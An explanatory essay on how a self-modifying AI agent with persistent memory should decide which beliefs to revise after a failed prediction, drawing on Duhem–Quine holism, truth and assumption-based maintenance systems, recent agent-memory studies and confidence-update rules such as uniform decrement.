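# Which beliefs a self-modifying agent should give up after a failed prediction

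## One failed prediction, many beliefs behind it

Belief revision is the problem of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. Philosophers have studied it in people and scientific communities, and computer scientists have studied it in databases and reasoning programs. It now also arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, because many of them keep memories from one task to the next. Such an agent records what it believes about its surroundings, reads the record before its next task, and corrects it when something goes wrong.

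An agent's belief store is the memory where it keeps its beliefs and can later edit them. A belief is a stored statement that the agent uses to work out what to expect or do. Using the word "belief" doesn't imply that the agent has or lacks a mind. Each belief has a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1. Confidences don't have to obey the laws of probability, and an agent may treat them as scores that go up and down.

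An agent is self-modifying if it edits the beliefs that guide its later judgement. Some agents can also edit their revision rule, the procedure by which they change beliefs. An agent built on a language model can make either kind of edit by rewriting a text file that it will read later, without changing the underlying neural network.

A wrong edit to an agent's beliefs generally does harm for longer than a wrong answer. Suppose a scheduling agent tells a colleague that a report will be ready at 6:00, and it arrives at 7:00. The colleague loses an hour, but the mistake has no further effect. If the agent responds by recording that the server clock runs an hour slow, when the clock is in fact right, it will miscalculate the deadline of every job that uses the clock by an hour until something prompts it to recheck that entry. The wrong deadlines will cause new failures, which the agent will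 have to explain while still trusting the false belief.

### The report due at 6:00

For example, the scheduling agent uses four beliefs to predict that the report will be ready by 6:00.

| Belief | Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| J | The job takes under two hours | 0.98 |
| T | The server clock runs on UTC (the international reference time) | 0.90 |
| F | The input file arrives by 3:00 | 0.70 |
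| L | The log of finishing times is accurate | 0.95 |

F and J together give the hour at which the job should finish. T specifies which 6:00 the agent means, since the agent reads the time from the server. L is included because the agent reads the log instead of watching the report appear, and if the log is wrong, the agent cannot tell a late report from a bad entry.

The four beliefs are independent, so knowing whether one is true gives no information about the others. For simplicity, we assume the prediction succeeds if all four are true and fails if any is false. Real schedules are more forgiving, and a file that came at 3:10 would probably do no harm, but the difficulty arises even in the simple case.

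Now 6:00 passes and the log shows no finished report. If the prediction had rested on J alone, the agent would know what to conclude. From "if J is true, the report is ready" and "the report is not ready", it follows that J is false, a step that logicians call modus tollens. With four beliefs, and P for the prediction, the same step runs:

- If J and T and F and L are all true, then P is true.
- P is false.
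- Therefore J, T, F and L are not all true.

The agent may conclude that at least one of the four is false. It may not conclude which, or how many.

Four beliefs, each either true or false, can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. The failure rules out only one of these combinations, the one in which all four are true. Of the remaining 15, four contain one false belief, six contain two, four contain three, and one contains four. Each belief is true in 7 of the 15 and false in 8. This count doesn't include the agent's confidence in each belief, so it doesn't distinguish J, at 0.98, from F, at 0.70. With ten beliefs behind a prediction, a failure rules out only one combination in 1,024.

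Deciding which belief to blame is an example of what computer scientists call the credit assignment problem. Many parts contribute to one outcome, and the credit or blame has to be divided among them. When a chess program loses after forty moves, the result alone does not identify the bad move. Engineers training a neural network have a workable answer, because they can calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The agent cannot do this calculation for a stored sentence such as "the server clock runs on UTC", so it needs some other rule.

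### From physics to the whole of belief

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in science early in the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, the physicist combines it with other theories, and needs still others to establish whether the predicted event happened, since nobody can read an instrument without some theory of how it works. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that among all these propositions "there is at least one error", and has to look for it by other means. The view that observation tests beliefs only in groups is called holism. In the scheduling example, L corresponds to the physicist's trust in the instruments.

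In one of Duhem's examples, F. E. Neumann had supposed that the vibration in a ray of polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among many other things, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist who gives up this assumption and measures intensity by mean potential energy instead can accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

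Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. A software agent is sometimes closer to the watchmaker because it can often check individual beliefs separately, for example by querying a clock or looking up a file's arrival time, although each check relies on further beliefs.

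Two failed predictions can look alike but require changes to different beliefs. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, discusses two examples from astronomy. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and questioned the number of planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. Leverrier then tried the same approach on Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun was advancing slightly too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century according to an 1898 measurement. He postulated another planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's theory with general relativity, from which an advance of about 43 seconds follows.

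Newton's theory was a central belief, meaning that many predictions rest on it. The number of planets was an auxiliary belief, which links a central belief to a particular prediction. In the scheduling example, T is closest to a central belief because the agent uses the clock for every job, while F concerns one file. The astronomers' record doesn't support a simple rule about which kind to suspect. Blaming the auxiliary belief worked for Uranus, but it also led people to look for a planet that does not exist.

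Duhem restricted his thesis to physics. He thought a physiologist could set theory aside during an experiment. For example, they could cut the anterior root of a spinal nerve and record whether the part of the body it supplies loses movement but keeps feeling. But Duhem conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer relies on physicists' theories.

About half a century later, the American philosopher Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended holism to everything anyone believes, from casual facts of geography to mathematics and logic. He pictured these beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, people must change something, but they have wide latitude in what to change. He concluded that any statement "can be held true come what may" if the believer makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. For example, someone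 who sees no brick houses on Elm Street can go on believing in them by pleading hallucination. He also concluded that "no statement is immune to revision", including the law of excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation is true. Some physicists and philosophers had proposed giving up that law to simplify quantum mechanics.

On this view, many of the scheduling agent's beliefs besides J, T, F and L could be at fault. They include the arithmetic it used to add two hours to 3:00, and even the logic behind the count of 16, since the count assumes that every belief is either true or false.

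Writers often combine Duhem's and Quine's positions as the "Duhem–Quine thesis", but Gillies gives good reasons to separate them. Duhem applied his thesis to some hypotheses and thought a test involved a limited group of them, whereas Quine applied his to all statements and took the group to be the whole of science. Gillies sides with Duhem on the size of the group, because Adams and Leverrier used many assumptions to compute the orbit of Uranus, but none about the habits of honeybees. He sides with Quine on logic, because Duhem believed that Aristotle had settled the laws of deduction for all time, but later logicians have revised and extended them.

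Quine later wrote of testing "clusters of sentences just inclusive enough to have critical semantic mass", meaning enough sentences to imply something observable. Many readers took this as a retreat. Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that it was a shift of emphasis and that Quine never gave up the claim that every statement could in principle be revised.

For an agent, the limited version is usually more useful. A prediction about one report depends on beliefs that the agent may be able to list, and questioning arithmetic every time a file arrived late would not help. The wider version becomes relevant when the agent can also edit its revision rule.

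### What logic allows and what is reasonable

Even if any belief can survive any failed prediction, it does not follow that an agent is free to keep whichever beliefs it likes, as two critics of Quine explain.

Grünbaum (1962), in *The falsifiability of theories*, asked whether a hypothesis can always be rescued by changing other beliefs. Suppose a hypothesis H and a set of auxiliary beliefs A together imply an observation O, but O does not occur. To keep H and also account for what did happen, we need a replacement set A′ such that H and A′ together imply not-O. As Verhaegh sets out the argument, we can't assume in advance that a suitable A′ exists. We can guarantee one by letting words change their meaning. For example, "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" will survive all evidence if "ordinary buttermilk" comes to mean arsenic, but this keeps only the wording of the original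 hypothesis. So the thesis that any hypothesis can be rescued is false if meanings must stay fixed, and trivial if they may change.

Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". This did not trouble him much, because he doubted that anyone could sharply distinguish changing a belief from changing a meaning.

Other parts of Grünbaum's case are disputed. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, judges his counterexample from geometry unsuccessful, and Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, objects that the thesis Grünbaum attacked under Duhem's name is closer to Quine's. The dilemma about meaning does not depend on either point, and it applies directly to agents that edit text. An agent could change F to "the input file arrives by 3:00 on days without delays". Then no late file would contradict the entry, but the entry would no longer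 help to predict when a report will be ready.

In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan accepted that a believer can always restore consistency by deleting the auxiliary beliefs that connected the threatened belief to the failed prediction, without replacing them. But he argued that no one has shown this is ever reasonable, let alone always. The deleted beliefs usually helped to explain other things too. Without them, the believer can no longer explain those things and loses the evidence that those explanations provided.

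The scheduling agent could quickly suffer this loss. Suppose it wants to keep J, T and F, and so deletes L. Its remaining beliefs no longer conflict with what it saw in the log, because it no longer trusts the log. But it is now worse at its job, because it can't tell when any other job finished. And if its confidence in J came from hundreds of past entries in the same log, J has lost its support too.

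Duhem had already said that "Pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments", and he called whatever else is needed "good sense". His example was the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who kept adding corrections to defend the theory that light consists of particles. Biot gave up after Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the reverse of what the particle theory implied. Logic did not force him to, because he could have changed another assumption, but Duhem thought that by then it would have been unreasonable to go on. Duhem also admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a scientific quarrel usually claim to have it. An agent that has to update its stored beliefs before the next job needs a rule it can carry out, though good sense may be enough for a community of physicists with decades to argue.

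The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* raises a complication for Laudan's reply. Laudan appeals to principles of good reasoning that go beyond deductive logic, but on Quine's view those principles are beliefs like any others, and people may revise them too. An argument against Quine that relies on them therefore assumes part of what is in dispute. This matters little in practice if designers fix an agent's revision rule, because the rule is then separate from the agent's stored beliefs and can be applied to all of them. But an agent that can rewrite its own rule is in the position Quine described, since after a failed prediction it could save a favoured belief by changing the standard for giving beliefs up.

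### Consistency among neighbours

In Quine's picture, a change to one belief can call for changes to any other. A real agent cannot compare every belief with every other, and any large set of beliefs will contain unnoticed contradictions. A recent model that treats agents as "belief webs" starts from this fact. In this model, an agent's beliefs are typically consistent with nearby beliefs but not necessarily with all the others, except perhaps at the limit of ideal rationality. The model borrows from Oliver Richardson's probabilistic dependency graphs and from Garrabrant induction, in which simulated traders bet on the truth of logical statements. Both are formal frameworks that can represent an inconsistent whole. The model itself is still an informal sketch, so it is better evidence of what makes belief revision difficult than of how well any particular agent would do it.

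The premise is probably right for most agents with large memories, and if so, it limits what a repair can achieve. After the late report, the agent might lower F and then adjust the beliefs close to it, such as the expected start times of other jobs that wait for the same file. But an old note from a different project, recording that this supplier always delivers by 2:30, could remain unchanged. The agent would then hold two incompatible beliefs about one supplier and use whichever it happened to retrieve. A group of neighbouring beliefs could also come to agree with one another while all of them are wrong. Whether belief webs can escape from such a state is an open question.

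### Two errors and three rules

An agent that revises its beliefs after every failure can go wrong in two opposite ways.

Erosion is the gradual loss of confidence in a true belief because of failures it did not cause. Suppose the clock does run on UTC, and reports are late only because files are late. If the agent blames T a little for each late report, its confidence in T will fall every time a file is late. Central beliefs are most at risk because the most predictions depend on them, so they are involved in the most failures.

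Shielding means keeping a false belief by always blaming other beliefs. Suppose an administrator has switched the server to local time, so T is false. The file has been late before, and F has the lowest confidence of the four, so the agent blames F. It may do the same the next day and the day after. Each failure then lowers the agent's confidence in F and makes it more likely to blame F again, while its confidence in T stays at 0.90.

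An agent can give up a true belief or keep a false one, and measures against one error tend to make the other more likely. If the agent spares its best-supported beliefs, including T, it is less likely to give up T whether T is true or false. After a single failed prediction, it may be unable to tell which is the case.

There are three main candidates for the rule. Uniform decrement lowers the agent's confidence in every belief behind the failed prediction by the same amount. With an entrenchment ordering, the agent ranks the beliefs by how unwilling it is to give them up, and gives up the lowest. The Bayesian rule treats the confidences as probabilities and divides the blame according to how likely each belief is to be false, given that the prediction failed.

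## Finding the beliefs a prediction rested on

Before an agent can apply any of the three rules, it needs a list of the beliefs behind the failed prediction. In the example, we gave the agent that list: J, T, F and L. A real agent may store thousands of beliefs, and if it didn't record which ones it used when it made the prediction, it can only guess afterwards.

A dependency record lists the beliefs and evidence from which an agent derived a belief or prediction. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a general-purpose program for keeping these records, which he called a truth maintenance system and later a reason maintenance system. A separate program does the reasoning and sends each inference to Doyle's program, which then determines which beliefs currently have support.

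### Tracing a contradiction back to its assumptions

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified account of the system. Each recorded reason has three parts:

- the inlist, which contains the beliefs the agent must hold for the reason to apply
- the outlist, which contains the beliefs the agent must not hold
- the consequent, which is the belief that follows.

A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons applies, and "out" otherwise. "Out" means that the agent does not hold the belief, not that it believes the opposite.

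An outlist lets an agent assume something by default. For example, F could have an empty inlist and an outlist containing "there is evidence that the file will be late". The agent then believes F until it finds such evidence. Doyle calls this kind of belief an assumption. A premise has both lists empty, so the agent always holds it.

Doyle's program requires the chain of reasons for a belief to start from something other than that belief. Otherwise, the agent could believe J because reports usually come on time, and use J as its reason for believing that reports usually come on time. Neither belief would then have any basis.

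The scheduling agent's records might look like this:

| Belief | Inlist | Outlist |
|---|---|---|
| J, T, F and L (each) | empty | evidence against it |
| D: the job finishes by 5:00 | F, J | empty |
| P: the log shows the report by 6:00 | D, T, L | empty |
| O: at 6:00 the log shows no report | empty | empty |
| Contradiction | P, O | empty |

Doyle's program treats every belief as a meaningless symbol, so the reasoning program has to mark P and O as contradictory. Doyle's program then traces the contradiction back to P and O, P back to D, T and L, and D back to F and J. The trace ends at J, T, F and L, and skips every assumption that played no part, however recently the agent made it. Computer scientists call this dependency-directed backtracking. In the older method, chronological backtracking, a program undoes its latest choice first, even if that choice had nothing to do with the failure.

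The program then picks one of the four assumptions and defeats it. To defeat F, it adds a reason for believing the entry on F's outlist, so F goes out. It never gives up a premise, so it leaves in place any contradiction that rests on premises alone.

For this reason, the agent should enter as a premise only what it observed, that the log has no entry, and use L to infer anything about the report. Suppose it instead entered "the report is not ready at 6:00" as a premise, and predicted from D and T that the report would be ready. L would then not appear in the trace. If the report was in fact ready and the log was wrong, the agent would look for the mistake among J, T and F and never find it. Duhem made the same point about physicists and their instruments.

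Once the agent gives up F, the program withdraws whatever depended on it. D had no other reason supporting it, so the program withdraws D, and P along with it. If the agent had planned to start a second job at 3:00 with the same file, that plan loses its basis too. J, T and L are unaffected.

An agent can keep a belief after losing one reason for it if it has another, independent reason. Suppose the agent believes J because of past entries in the log and because it timed a test run itself. If it gives up L, it loses the first reason for J but still has the second. Removing a belief altogether, called contraction, requires removing all of the reasons for it.

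### Keeping several suspects open

Doyle's program immediately chooses which belief to give up, because it requires the beliefs it currently holds to be consistent. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objected that this is often too soon. If A and B conflict, an agent should avoid conclusions that need both, but it can still draw conclusions from A alone and from B alone. Doyle's program allows only one of them at a time, so an agent can't compare two explanations side by side. Going back is also hard, because the only direct way to change an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which the program cannot later remove.

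In de Kleer's system, a justification consists of the belief it supports, the beliefs that support it, and the reasoning program's description of the inference. Each belief also has a label, which lists the sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. The label leaves out any set that contains a smaller listed set, and any set already found to be contradictory. If J follows from the log, and separately from an assumption R that the test run was typical, its label contains {L} and {R}. To find out whether J survives without L, the system only has to check J's label for a set that doesn't include L.

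After the late report, the system records {J, T, F, L} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. Later work on diagnosis calls this a conflict set and uses it to choose tests. The system doesn't yet give up any of the four. The agent can still use a deadline it worked out from T alone, or an estimate based on F and J. It only has to avoid conclusions that need all four.

This suits an agent that can't yet tell which belief is false, but it only postpones the choice. Tomorrow the colleague will again ask when the report will be ready, and the agent's answer will depend on the same four beliefs.

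The system also needs more computation as assumptions are added, since each new one doubles the number of possible sets. De Kleer recommends it for tasks that require exploring many of the possible solutions, and says that making it stop at a few takes extra work. On such tasks, the records can prevent a lot of repeated work. In one of his small search problems, trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations and chronological backtracking takes 14, eight of which he shows are avoidable.

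### An assumption missing from the record

Both systems can trace only what the reasoning program reported. The problem with this appears only when we stop assuming, for simplicity, that the prediction succeeds whenever J, T, F and L are all true.

Suppose the agent also assumed, without recording it, that the job starts as soon as the file arrives. The file arrives at 2:50, but another job occupies the server until 4:30, so the report job starts then, runs for an hour and 40 minutes, and finishes at 6:10. All four recorded beliefs are true, but the trace leads only to them, so the agent will give up a true belief whichever one it picks.

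An agent can guard against this by adding to every prediction the assumption that nothing else interfered. The list then always has a place for causes the agent didn't think of. The agent won't learn what went wrong by blaming this assumption, but doing so leaves J, T, F and L unchanged. If the agent keeps blaming it for the same kind of failure, the agent should look for a missing assumption and add that to the list.

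### Whether an agent should keep its reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs to keep track of the reasons for its beliefs. On the foundations approach, as Doyle defines it, an agent should hold a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence approach, the agent may hold a belief as long as it fits logically with its other beliefs, wherever it came from, and when new information forces a change, the agent keeps as many of its old beliefs as it can.

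The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who defended a coherence theory, argued that people rarely remember why they came to believe something, so if they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. He also thought they shouldn't try to remember, because that would fill their minds with information they don't need. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes his principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", which he used to argue that nobody has to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Harman (1984) applied the worry only to explicit beliefs, since a person can have any number of implicit ones without clutter.

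Harman holds that people should give up a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they have forgotten those reasons. This rule seems sensible, but it is hard to follow without records. Suppose the scheduling agent learns that the log has been wrong for months. If it no longer knows that J came from the log, it will leave J at 0.98.

Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of the formal theory of belief revision, also objected that keeping reasons requires too much computation and is unnecessary, because an entrenchment ordering can sometimes contain the same information. Doyle replied that any ordering detailed enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much computation to update as the reasons themselves. He also argued that the two approaches differ less than people had supposed, since his own program is designed to change as few beliefs as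 possible, as the coherence approach requires.

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Anthony Gillies (not the Gillies who wrote the paper on Duhem and Quine) go further than Doyle. They argue that no theory of belief revision can work if it is based only on which beliefs an agent holds and how they are logically related. The theory must also include the arguments behind the beliefs, and allow later information to defeat an argument.

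The case for keeping reasons seems stronger for software agents. Harman's point about forgetting applies less to them, because they can easily store their reasons in a file. Clutter is still a problem, since a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but an agent can leave the reasons in the file and read them only when it doubts a belief.

### When the evidence is gone

Some reasons will be missing anyway. If an administrator deletes old logs to save space, the scheduling agent may be unable to say where J came from. Should it then trust J less?

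In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that an agent should sometimes keep a belief that its current evidence no longer supports. He first considers a case in which a renowned biologist tells you that frogs have three livers, and years later you still believe it but have forgotten the conversation. Your belief still seems reasonable, but Schwarz sets the case aside because you may still have evidence for it. If you generally form such beliefs on good grounds, the fact that you hold this one suggests that you once had good grounds for it.

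In Schwarz's own example, you start to build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat on Monday, and on Friday you switch it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On one common view of evidence, your evidence now gives you no more reason to think you are the original than to think you are the copy. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the original, because you have learned nothing that you would have counted on Monday as a reason for doubt.

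He gives three arguments for this. First, if you became unsure, you would also become unsure whether you had ever been a child, so your beliefs would predictably become less accurate. Second, you could lose money. In a version where you duplicate your whole body, you pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket that is worth $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you are no longer sure that you did, so you sell it back for 60 cents, losing 30 cents. Third, you could make yourself believe comforting things. If you were afraid that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could arrange for 100 duplicates of yourself with harmless lumps, and then become confident that you were one of them.

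Schwarz admits that his cases are far-fetched and that matching belief to present evidence may work well in ordinary situations. He also allows an exception for agents who have reason to doubt their own rationality. So his argument doesn't show that an agent should keep every belief whose source is missing. But it does support treating the discovery that an old log was wrong, and not the log's deletion, as evidence against J. In practice, an agent should record which of the two happened.

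The frog example also assumes that the believer usually forms beliefs well. A belief is evidence for itself only under that condition, which agents built on language models often don't meet.

### Linking lessons to their sources

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write lessons for themselves. After each task, a language model reads a record of the agent's actions and writes short pieces of advice for later tasks. The only feedback it gets is whether the task succeeded, so it has to guess which actions mattered.

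For example, one lesson from a simulated household was that a task with a lamp ends once the object is next to the lit lamp. In one of the runs that produced this lesson, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. An agent that followed the lesson lit a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished, and failed, although it could do the same task without any memory.

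Lee and colleagues built a memory system, WikiTrace, that lets an agent check a lesson against its source. For each past run, WikiTrace stores up to three lessons, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the complete record, with links between them. The agent starts each new task with all the lessons. It is instructed to follow the links if a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or disagrees with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

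The tests covered eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting and customer service. The agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the same lessons and their links. To check how often memory did harm, the tests also measured the failure rate on tasks that the agent had solved in at least two of three attempts without memory. This rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. The links raised the cost per task by 17%.

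The stored records may not have produced all of this gain. Only the agent with links was instructed to check its lessons, and on the text-based tasks it did better than the agent without links even in runs where it opened no record. It also reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instructions may have made it more selective. The records do seem to have helped when the agent got stuck. When a blocked attempt led it to look up a specific fact in a past run, it scored 17.3 points higher than the agent without links.

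WikiTrace partly addresses Harman's worry about clutter, because it keeps the reasons in storage until the agent needs them. But every lesson still goes into the prompt, which gets longer as the memory grows.

### Failures that no stored belief caused

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures by agents using WikiTrace, the unlinked lessons or one of three other memory systems. Without memory, the agent had solved each of these tasks in all three attempts. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first difference that led to the failure, and judged the cause.

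| Cause of the failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item in memory | 70 |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 |
| It misused a sound item | 45 |
| It followed a sound item and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any item in memory | 171 |

In 285 of the 355 failures (80%), the agent had not acted on a false stored belief. If it had lowered its confidence in a stored belief after each failure, that belief would usually have been true, which is how erosion begins. When the agent applied a belief outside its scope, it might still have reason to edit the belief, but only to clarify when it applies.

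These counts are approximate. The judging model counted a link to memory only if the agent's reasoning mentioned an item or its actions followed one, so it could have missed items that influenced the agent less visibly. The proportions also depend on how the memory was written. Wrong items accounted for 31 of 101 failures with ExpeL, which stores general rules, but only 2 of 68 with AWM, which stores workflows from successful runs. The sample also leaves out tasks the agent could not reliably do in the first place.

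Another of their results supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the judging model. When they reran the agent with no memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually solved before. The agent had no stored lessons in these runs, so they couldn't have caused the failures.

A list of candidates therefore needs to include the agent's own mistakes in carrying out the task. The scheduling agent may have opened yesterday's log or searched for the wrong job name. Before it changes J, T, F or L, it should check for such mistakes and confirm that it actually used those four beliefs. A record made at the time of the prediction is better for confirming this than an explanation written after the failure, which may name beliefs that played no part.

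### Whether language models can work out what to withdraw

After an agent gives up a belief, it still has to decide which conclusions to give up as well. An agent built on a language model might try to do this by rereading its notes, without a separate program like Doyle's. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested how well ten models with publicly available weights do this.

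In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer, because B has the highest score. In other versions another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

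The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on this task and on three existing tests of reasoning.

| Task | Before withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| bAbI (following events in a story) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |

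The models often dropped a conclusion along with one of its supports, even though another remained. The candidate task shows this most clearly because every model got the first answer right. On the logic tests, many first answers were wrong, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. bAbI is an exception, since the models did worse there when the answer should change.

When the models wrote out brief reasoning before answering, they kept the right candidate 74.5% of the time instead of 46.7%. Explicitly telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising their accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay the same. Further training on a task raised this accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points on the same task, but training on the candidate task added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the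 others. The models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general skill.

All ten models are small, with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better. An agent doesn't have to rely on a model for this step, though. In Doyle's system, B would have two recorded reasons. The first has "B has priority" on its inlist, and the second has "B has the highest score" on its inlist and "some candidate has priority" on its outlist. If B loses its priority, the second reason applies and B stays in.

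*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) argues that designers of agents should look again at such algorithms from the 1970s and 1980s, because their inventors had to make them run on limited hardware. Later formal theory sets stricter standards, but applying it exactly can take too much computation for a large belief store. An agent could use a language model to write the reasons for its beliefs and a conventional program to work out what follows when one of those reasons is removed. This would still depend on the language model writing the reasons correctly, and the lesson about the lamp shows how that can go wrong.

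## Lowering every belief by the same amount

Uniform decrement is the simplest of the three rules. A cut of 0.10 after the late report lowers J from 0.98 to 0.88, T from 0.90 to 0.80, F from 0.70 to 0.60 and L from 0.95 to 0.85.

An equal cut doesn't account for the agent already doubting F much more than J. If we count doubt as one minus confidence, the cut multiplies its doubt about J by six, from 0.02 to 0.12, but raises its doubt about F by only a third, from 0.30 to 0.40. Dividing the blame according to probability would instead lower confidence in F to about 0.27 and in J only to about 0.95.

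The new confidences also conflict with what the agent has just learned. If the confidences are probabilities, the four doubts add up to the number of false beliefs the agent should expect. The failure showed that at least one belief is false, so the total should be at least 1, but after the cut it is 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.87. The agent would have had to cut its confidence in each belief by 0.1325 to reach 1. The required cut depends on how many beliefs there are and how much the agent trusted them, so no fixed cut suits every prediction.

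### Subtracting, scaling and counting

Instead of subtracting a fixed amount, an agent can multiply each confidence by a fixed factor, such as 0.9.

| Belief | Before | Subtract 0.10 | Multiply by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.882 |
| T | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.810 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.630 |
| L | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.855 |

A confidence that shrinks by a factor never reaches zero. But the agent now loses the most confidence in the beliefs it trusted most (0.098 for J, compared with 0.07 for F), which makes the original problem slightly worse.

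Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use a version of this rule that also handles success. Their agent gives each stored memory a number Q, which estimates how useful the memory is. After a task with outcome r, it updates every memory that it had placed in the prompt:

Q_new = Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is a fixed fraction. If α is 0.1, a failure (r = 0) multiplies Q by 0.9, and a success (r = 1) moves Q a tenth of the way towards 1. As long as the tasks and the model stay the same, Q approaches, on average, the success rate of the tasks on which the agent used the memory. Q keeps fluctuating, but Zhang and colleagues prove that its long-run variance is at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of the outcomes. With α at 0.1 and a success rate of 80%, the standard deviation of Q is up to 0.09.

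The remaining option is to count. In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveR*, an agent scores each of its lessons as

(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

and periodically deletes those with low scores. A new lesson starts at 0.5. One failure matters less as the evidence grows. A lesson with 8 successes in 10 uses drops from 0.75 to 0.69 after another failure, while one with 80 in 100 only drops from 0.794 to 0.786.

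This makes counters steady but slow to respond to a change. Suppose T has been used in 100 predictions, 97 of them successful, when an administrator switches the server to local time. A plain ratio of successes to uses would fall below 0.40 only after 143 failures in a row. From the same 0.97, the MemRL formula with α at 0.1 would take nine failures, and subtracting 0.10 each time would take six.

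### What the rule has in its favour

Uniform decrement only requires the agent to store one or two numbers for each belief and do a little arithmetic after each task. The agent doesn't need a dependency record like the one Doyle's program keeps, because the update is the same however the prediction followed from the beliefs. It needs only a list of the memories in the prompt, which most agents can log easily.

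The rule is also reasonable when the agent starts out equally confident in every candidate. If J, T, F and L were independent and each had a confidence of 0.90, the failure would give the agent no reason to suspect one more than another, so it should lower them equally. It would only have to calculate the size of the cut, which is about 0.19 under the rules of probability. An agent that has just written a set of lessons and has no reason to prefer any of them is in roughly this position.

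Another advantage is that the agent can't keep a false belief by always blaming a different one. If T is false, every prediction that uses it fails, and T loses 0.10 each time until it reaches zero after nine failures. But by then F is also at zero, L is at 0.05 and J is at 0.08, so the agent has given up nearly everything else it knew about the report along with the false belief.

A rough score may still be good enough for choosing which memories to read. In tests that included coding, household chores and operating-system tasks, the MemRL agent beat the strongest competing memory system by an average of 3.8% in the share of tasks it solved at least once. But a memory that tends to accompany success isn't necessarily true.

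### How a true belief loses confidence

The main problem with uniform decrement is erosion. Suppose the agent adds 0.02 to each belief behind a successful prediction and subtracts 0.10 from each belief behind a failed one. T is true, but 20% of the predictions that use it fail for other reasons, such as late files. The average change in T per use is then

0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016 − 0.020 = −0.004

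Over 100 uses this comes to −0.4, which lowers T from 0.90 to 0.50. If 24 of the 100 predictions fail instead of the average 20, a difference of only one standard deviation, T falls to 0.02.

More generally, let q be the share of predictions that fail, u the rise after a success and d the cut after a failure. The average change per use is

(1 − q)u − qd = u − q(u + d)

This is zero when q = u/(u + d). With the numbers above, that is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. If more predictions than that fail, confidence in T drifts towards 0, and if fewer fail, it drifts towards 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether T is true, so confidence in a false belief can rise if its error is usually too small to make a prediction fail. An example is the belief that a clock is right when it runs a minute slow.

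A belief's total drop is its average change per use multiplied by the number of uses, so the beliefs the agent uses most drop the most. Suppose the agent makes five predictions a day that rely on T and one that relies on a note about a particular file, and 20% of each kind fail for reasons unrelated to either belief. T drops by 0.4 in 20 days, while the note takes 100 days to drop as much.

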